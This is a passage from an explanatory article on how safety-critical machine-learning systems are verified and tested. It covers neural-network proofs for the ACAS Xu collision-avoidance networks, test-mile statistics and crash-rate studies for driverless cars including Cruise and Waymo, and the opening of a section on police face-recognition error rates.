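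As with the cruise-altitude adviser, testers can compare the networks with the table they replace. But the table has entries only for the points on its grid, while the networks also give answers for every point in between. Networks of this kind also sometimes disagree with their tables. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents two simplified systems modelled on ACAS X, in which the networks gave the table's advisory 94.9% and 97.9% of the time. Counting the disagreements does not show which of them are dangerous.

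Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Each gives ranges for the inputs and a condition that the scores must meet within those ranges. Property 3, for example, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5° of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both aircraft above a stated speed. In these cases, "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

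| | Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone | Not "clear" | 42 | All proved |
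| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away, previous advisory "clear" | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
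| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |

### A proof on two neurons

A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks a property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

Katz and colleagues explain their method on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron computes max(0, x), so it passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. The second computes max(0, −x). The output is the sum of the two. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, inclusive, and the property to check is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

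The verifier first computes the range of each neuron. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is above 1.5, so the property is still unproved. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which is impossible for any value of x.

The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the first neuron is on (x is positive) or off:

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
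|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both halves the output is at most 1, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If the limit had been 0.8, a bound of 1 would not have shown whether the network met it, so the verifier would have tested particular inputs. At x = 1 the output is 1, which exceeds the limit, and anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network.

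The number of splits makes verification difficult. With 300 neurons, each on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A practical verifier has to avoid most of the splits.

### Reluplex

Their own verifier, Reluplex, builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. A network would be such a system if its neurons did not switch on and off. Reluplex treats a neuron's values before and after the switch as separate variables, lets them be inconsistent at first, and then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into separate on and off cases only after five repairs have failed. It also tightens the bounds on the neurons' values as it goes, and the researchers often found that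 after splitting about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three. The ten properties were harder. There were 171 pairs of a property and a network to check. Reluplex proved that the property held for 130 pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. Property 6 took about 50 hours on a single network.

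All but one of the counterexamples concerned property 2. The researchers examined these and judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The property was mistaken because it didn't allow for the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. If the drone is already turning, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, in which the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

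Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check robustness to small input changes. A network is δ-robust at a particular input if it gives the same advisory whenever each input number changes by at most δ. They tested one network at five arbitrary inputs. At three, the advisory stayed the same for changes of up to 0.1, the largest they tried. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 could alter the advisory, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. A network can be robust at an input and still give the wrong advisory, so this check only helps where the original advisory is known to be right. The researchers could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

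### Bound propagation

The best current verifiers put a sloping line above and below each neuron, where the simple method above used fixed numbers. If a neuron's incoming total z can be anything between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives

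(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, so the verifier proves without any splits that the output never exceeds 1. The lines give a tighter bound than fixed numbers because they express both neurons in terms of the same x.

This method is called bound propagation. In a real network, the verifier combines the lines across all the layers and adjusts each α to make the final bound as tight as it can. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits a neuron or the input range in two and bounds each half separately. It drops any half it has proved and keeps splitting the rest, a procedure called branch-and-bound. The calculations suit graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

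*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the gain in speed. The organisers used the same ten properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. With a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all of them, including property 7, which Reluplex had failed to solve. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

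### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Even a full set of such proofs would not show that the aircraft stay apart. Under the conditions of property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone about 20 feet sideways. The 42 proofs of property 3 are correct, but the turn they guarantee would come too late to help.

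Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". To prove safety, they analysed the network together with the motion of the aircraft. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then used the limits on how sharply the aircraft could manoeuvre to calculate which cells the encounter could reach one second later, and repeated this step. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near-collision, the aircraft will stay apart indefinitely. The calculation deliberately overestimates which cells are reachable, so a proof of safety holds for the real network, but a near-collision in the reachable set may be a false alarm.

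They proved both of their simplified systems safe, within limits. The first advises climbs and descents, and the proof assumed that the intruder flies level. The proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. It also failed if the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, because the network kept reversing its advice. A rule against reversing more than once fixed this.

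Their second system advises turns, as ACAS Xu does, but they fixed the speeds of both aircraft. Checking the networks took 227 hours of processor time and proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart. When they allowed for errors of up to 5% in the measured position, they could no longer prove the system safe.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did the corresponding analysis for the original 45 networks and the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at a constant speed, and a drone that followed every advisory immediately and exactly. These assumptions favour the networks, so a system that is unsafe under them is very unlikely to be safe in real conditions.

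The researchers worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as the aircraft being at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million cases. For each case, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that led to the collision. If so, they went back another second. A case is safe when no remaining earlier position could have led to it. If the steps lead back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they form a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

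This only works if the number of positions is finite, so Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They then replayed each path on the original networks, without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow drone started to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but still collided with it. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight and would not have collided without the system, but the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

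In a third case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone. At that point the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180° to 180°, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

A slow drone can avoid a collision, at least in a head-on encounter. If the drone flies at 100 feet per second and the intruder at 1,200, and they start 60,760 feet apart, they take about 47 seconds to meet. In that time the drone can make a quarter turn and get more than 3,000 feet away from the intruder's path.

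### Proof compared with simulation

Developers had already tested the compressed system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, based on statistics about how real aircraft manoeuvre, with sensor noise added. Bak and Tran checked whether that many simulations would have revealed the collisions they had found. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with random starting positions and speeds for aircraft at the same height, and another 100 batches for aircraft whose heights were converging. They used the same ideal assumptions as in their proof.

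| | Same height throughout | Heights converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest drone speed in any unsafe simulation (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Drone speed in a collision found by working backwards (feet per second) | 882 | 964 |

When the drone and intruder were converging in height, about one simulation in 21 million ended in a collision, so a tester who ran a single batch would have had a 93% chance of seeing none. Even 150 million simulations produced none of the collisions that can happen at high drone speeds. The unsafe paths found at equal height mostly involved a slow drone, at about 80 knots on average, and an intruder at about 590 knots.

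Unlike Bak and Tran's method, simulation can estimate how often the system will fail, if the encounters are drawn from real traffic. A collision that needs a very unusual combination of speeds may hardly affect the overall risk. But the usual measure compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, and Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on it and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, such as the one where the drone turned back.

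They also proved safety for part of the speed range. With the drone's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, and none led back to a valid start. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks.

The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product to rely on the proof. Bak and Tran suggest that the rounding could make certification easier, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. Their method works for networks of any size or design because it only needs to run the network, but every extra input multiplies the number of grid points. The method is therefore practical for five inputs but not for the thousands of pixels in an image.

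These results come from an early prototype under test conditions. They show that networks can satisfy most of a list of sensible properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition for neural network verifiers ranked 13 tools on 24 sets of problems in its main track. The 2025 main track had seven tools and 16 sets, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won both years. Vibecheck came second in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

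The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the problems came from tiny text classifiers, all of which it solved, and without them its share was 91%. Some sets were much harder than others:

| Networks | Parameters per network | Property to prove | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties above | 186 of 186 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Numerical codes close to those of a sentence and its rewordings get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
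| Estimates of remaining life for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Output changes little, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

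A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network is more than 70 times as large as any of the traffic-sign classifiers, but the winning tool proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties. For the traffic-sign classifiers, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

The overall share would probably be lower on problems taken directly from industry, because the participants vote on which sets go into the main track and some proposers adapt their networks to suit the tools. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers. The networks for aircraft parts are closer to a real application, and they came from Collins Aerospace, which makes the cruise-altitude adviser. None of the sets contains a large language model. The text classifiers are small networks that sort sentences after a larger model has turned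 them into numbers.

A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They can check a counterexample by running the network, but they do not yet require tools to supply proofs that another program can check. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. The proofs may be correct, but the proposers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to detect.

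Rounding is another difficulty, because the mathematics usually treats a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them at every step. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error in Reluplex every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, so judges could in principle have to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it.

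Ladner and colleagues tightened this rule in 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the stated range, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample stands. If it comes within 0.0001 of doing so, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers admit that their run involves rounding too, so a very close case could come out differently on another computer. It could also come out differently on an aircraft whose computer rounds differently from the one used for the proof.

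### Why "all images of a pedestrian" is not a property

A verifier needs the set of inputs defined mathematically, usually as a range for each number. This suits ACAS Xu because each of its inputs is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" and know exactly which encounters that covers.

The inputs of a camera network are the brightness values of its pixels, and no list of ranges for those values can separate images that show a pedestrian from images that don't. For example, two photographs might show the same street, one with a pedestrian on the left and the other with a pedestrian on the right. Pixel ranges that cover both photographs also cover the empty street, because every pixel can take its value from the photograph in which nobody is standing at that spot. A network that reported a pedestrian for every image within these ranges would be wrong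 about the empty street. More complicated formulas do not solve the problem, because a formula that separated images with pedestrians from all others would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and would make the network unnecessary.

Researchers therefore prove something narrower. Most of the image problems in the competition start from one photograph and allow small changes to its pixels. One set covers tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and specifies the range of values each pixel takes during the movement.

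Another approach describes the images indirectly. In one set of problems, one network generates pictures of a vehicle on the road ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winner solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Each proof covers every picture that the first network can generate from the stated range of inputs. It does not cover real camera images that the first network never generates, and developers can only look for those by testing on real roads.

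## Automated driving: how many test miles are enough

The simplest way to test a driverless car is to drive it in traffic and count the crashes. This requires no specification or proof, but it takes a great many miles, and a short calculation shows how many.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car fails on any given mile with probability p, and each mile is an independent trial. The chance of driving one mile without failure is 1 − p, and the chance of driving n such miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer whose car has driven n miles without failure wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, the developer rules out any value of p that would have made this clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

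(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 failure-free miles, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the car fails fewer than three times per 1,000 miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applied this bound to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless car is no worse than that, a developer must drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US death rate has since moved between about 1.1 and 1.4. At those rates, the requirement would be between about 215 and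 275 million miles.

If someone dies during the test, the developer has to drive further to make the same claim. The total rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 580 million with two.

Most people also want to know more than whether the car is no worse than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock worked out the mileage for two harder questions, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

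| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

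The last row comes from the formula

n = λ_A × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ_H − λ_A)]²,

where λ_H is the human failure rate per mile and λ_A is the car's. The number 1.645 limits the risk of a false claim to 5%, and 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of passing. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the car's death rate is 5% below the human one, the developer needs 215 billion miles. If it is half the human one, about 1.1 billion are enough.

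These figures are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that it is neither, since the US death rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

The bound also assumes that the car stays the same throughout testing. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated, partly because every software update might invalidate the miles driven before it. Ladkin (2025) replied there that nothing about the questions or the calculations was dated. Both are right, because Koopman's objection makes the requirement stricter without changing the arithmetic. For safety-critical programs, Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends the cautious rule of treating a program as new after any fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. Under that rule, a fleet that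 drives 5 million miles without a death between updates can support a claim of no more than 60 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 55 times the human rate. Developers who update often must therefore assume that most of their evidence carries over from one version to the next. D'Amour and colleagues found differences between supposedly identical networks, which is a reason to doubt that assumption for a retrained model.

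### A limit older than machine learning

Ladkin was disappointed that the RAND study cited neither of two aerospace papers that had reached the same conclusion more than twenty years earlier. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

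Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood explains that progress slows because testers tend to hit the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing each one helps less.

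The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in a million runs will fail together once in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would produce, because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

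Statistical testing works for some small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests at Britain's defence laboratory of a control algorithm already in use. The oracle, which determined whether each output was correct, was a formal specification that a computer could run. One processor core ran 320 tests per second, so 4.61 million tests would take about four hours. If all of them passed, and if their inputs were distributed like those in real use, they would support a failure rate of at most one in a million with 99% confidence. Driving has no such oracle, and traffic limits how quickly a real car can accumulate test miles.

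For larger safety-critical programs, regulators relied on evidence about how engineers had designed and built the software. DO-178B, the predecessor of the aviation standard DO-178C, rejected numerical limits on software errors on the grounds that no available method could support them. It asked for reviewed requirements, traceability and coverage instead. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient for failure rates as low as one in a billion hours.

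Assessors of the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, combined evidence from the development process, extensive testing and an automated analysis of the code. Experts concluded that this evidence supported a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of one in 10,000. Developers of a learned driving model can supply test results and records of how they collected the data and trained the model. But they can't supply a code analysis that traces the decision to brake to particular lines, for the same reason that coverage was useless for the network in the cockpit.

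Sizewell B also had a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood shows that if the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is an independent 1% chance that the backup has any design fault, the two together fail at most once in a million demands. Such a backup works well for a reactor because shutting it down is nearly always the safe response. A car has no comparably safe response, since stopping dead is dangerous on a motorway and pulling over is dangerous if someone is lying beside the car.

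### Testing before release

Developers of driverless cars therefore combine several kinds of test, and each depends on a different assumption about how the test resembles real driving.

Engineers usually start with a scenario catalogue, a list of situations such as a car cutting in or a child running out from behind a van, each with a range of speeds and distances. They compile it from crash records, traffic law and their own test drives. A good test result carries over to real driving only if the catalogue includes the situations that will cause harm.

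Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, simulated real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But tests based on human crashes can't reveal crashes that only software would cause.

Simulation can also stage rare dangers more often than they occur on the road. Suppose a sudden cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles. The simulator can stage it once in 100 miles and count each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. This gives the right crash rate with far fewer simulated miles, but only if the engineers know how often the event really happens and can reproduce how people drive and what the sensors detect. If cut-ins are ten times more frequent than the engineers assumed, the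 crash rate from cut-ins is also ten times higher than estimated. Simulation also tests only a sample of situations, so, as with the collision-avoidance networks, it can miss failures that a proof would find.

Closed-track tests use the car's real sensors and brakes, with dummies and staged traffic. Relying on these tests assumes that a few runs with props resemble a busy street in the ways that matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a 1,000-mile test has a 95% chance of producing at least one crash. Such tests can therefore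 rule out a bad system quickly, but they can't confirm that a good one is as safe as a human driver.

Developers next test the car on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. The crash rate then describes the car and its supervisor together. After each takeover, engineers estimate what the car would have done by itself, and the test result depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles this way from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite a 2016 comparison with human drivers that found this was too few miles to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

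In silent running, also called shadow mode, a person drives while the software receives the sensor data and makes decisions that the car does not carry out. Engineers then look for moments when the software and the driver disagreed. The method is cheap, and a manufacturer can use it on customers' cars, as Elon Musk of Tesla proposed in 2016. But the software's decisions never affect what happens on the road, so if it would have braked two seconds earlier than the driver, engineers cannot observe how the car behind would have responded. Engineers who rely on silent running have to assume that comparing single decisions can stand in for testing whole manoeuvres, and that the human driver is a good enough oracle.

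Finally, developers release the car in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started a small service in Austin in 2024. Staged expansion limits the harm from an undiscovered fault, but it makes other road users part of the test and assumes little distribution shift, meaning that each new place is similar enough to the last.

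### Harm without a malfunction

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard on faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. A driverless car can also cause harm when every part works as designed. For example, a camera may meet its specification and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it must show that no unreasonable risk remains from gaps in the specification, performance limits or foreseeable misuse.

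The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and test how the car copes. If a known situation proves hazardous, they can improve the system or restrict where it drives. To find unknown hazards, they have to run varied simulations and long test drives until the remaining risk meets a target they have set. By the zero-failure bound, if 3 million miles reveal no new hazard, unknown hazards may still turn up as often as once in a million miles.

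Developers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim rests on narrower ones, such as that the car yields to pedestrians at night, and each of those rests on test results or analysis. Waymo's main claim is that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and the company checks every new version against acceptance criteria before release.

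A safety case lets an outsider find the weak step in an argument, but it doesn't turn the evidence into a failure rate. Littlewood notes that engineers often can't tell how much different kinds of evidence depend on each other. For example, good results in simulation and on a track add less confidence if both tests used the same scenario catalogue.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

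No part of the car had broken. The software did what its designers considered safe after most minor crashes, but in this situation the car should have stayed still. ISO 21448 describes this kind of hazard.

When Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then, its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the fleet had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the problem at least once in that distance, and would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance. Simulation could have exposed the fault much sooner, but only if somebody had thought to simulate a person trapped under the car after a collision.

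California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Cruise also admitted that its report to the federal regulator had left out the dragging. Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers depend on such reports.

### Crash rates on the road

The latest independent crash-rate study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers used the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government, from 2021 to 2024. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison group was all human driving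 in the same places and years, about 222 billion miles.

Operators had to report even slight scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes across all operators. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

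TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) reported that Waymo cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, but with so few crashes, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 60% to 76% for the reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often.

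The method has biases in both directions. Many drivers don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, so the human rate is probably too low, which makes Waymo look worse. But the operators write the accounts of their own crashes, which could make Waymo look better. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify such accounts for all US operators and checked the results against separate data on where the vehicles made contact. According to those data, the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them from the text. The IIHS researchers may have read more critically than the model, but they too worked from the operators' accounts.

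Waymo makes a similar comparison in its own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where it drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the total was 56.7 million miles.

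| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The ranges include chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not uncertainty in the human rates. The injury result is close to that of the IIHS researchers, who found 81% fewer injury crashes but also relied on Waymo for the mileage.

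One objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This supports the overall reduction but leaves the exact injury figure in some doubt.

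Other critics question how far the results apply. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The company's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Koopman warns that operators have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their cars look good, and that an average can hide a new danger to particular people. Waymo's baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing average human driving. It does not show whether the software drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

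Waymo's total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the zero-failure bound does not apply to it. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo did not cause that death, but it still counts, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which most of the drivers were blameless. The company says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes. It also collected those miles after release and with many software versions, so they can't show that the next version is safe.

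### The UN regulation

The United Nations body that sets vehicle rules for much of the world, known as WP.29, has drafted a general regulation on automated driving. The draft doesn't set a number of test miles. Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system and submit a safety case, which authorities would audit and check with track and road tests. They would also have to monitor their cars in service and report safety problems.

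WP.29 planned to vote on the text in June 2026. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so even if the vote went ahead as planned, the regulation could not be in force by early December. The existing UN rule for self-driving cars, Regulation No. 157, covers only automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h, with a driver who must take over when asked.

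## Police face recognition: error rates group by group

Face recognition needs to be tested separately on each demographic group, because at some settings the same program can make almost no mistakes on white men and get one in ten searches wrong for Black women. A single average, like a crash rate for everyone on the road, would hide this difference.

UK police forces use the Police National Database to identify people in images from CCTV, phone videos and doorbell cameras. Its face search had been running for about ten years when the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned independent tests of it in the winter of 2023.

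### How a face search works

A neural network converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a template. Its developers train it to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. To identify someone, an officer submits a picture, called the probe. The program compares its template with those of the stored photographs, called the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score. Every developer has its own scale for these scores, which are not probabilities. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions scales from 0 to 1 and from 300 to 10,000.

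The program gives the officer a list of candidates. The list can contain a fixed number of the best matches, however poor they are, or only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. If the person is not in the gallery, a fixed-length list will always consist of wrong people, while a search with a threshold should return no one.

Testers measure two rates:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person, out of all searches for people who are in the gallery.
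- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return anyone at all, out of all searches for people who are not in the gallery.

Lowering the match threshold raises the rates of both correct and false matches. The figures below come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the software behind the Police National Database.

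| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds another seven of every 100 people who are in the gallery, but 2.7% of searches for people who are not in it then return a false match. Lowering it further to 0.7 finds less than one more in 100, and a third of searches for people who are not in the gallery then return a false match.

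### The National Physical Laboratory's test

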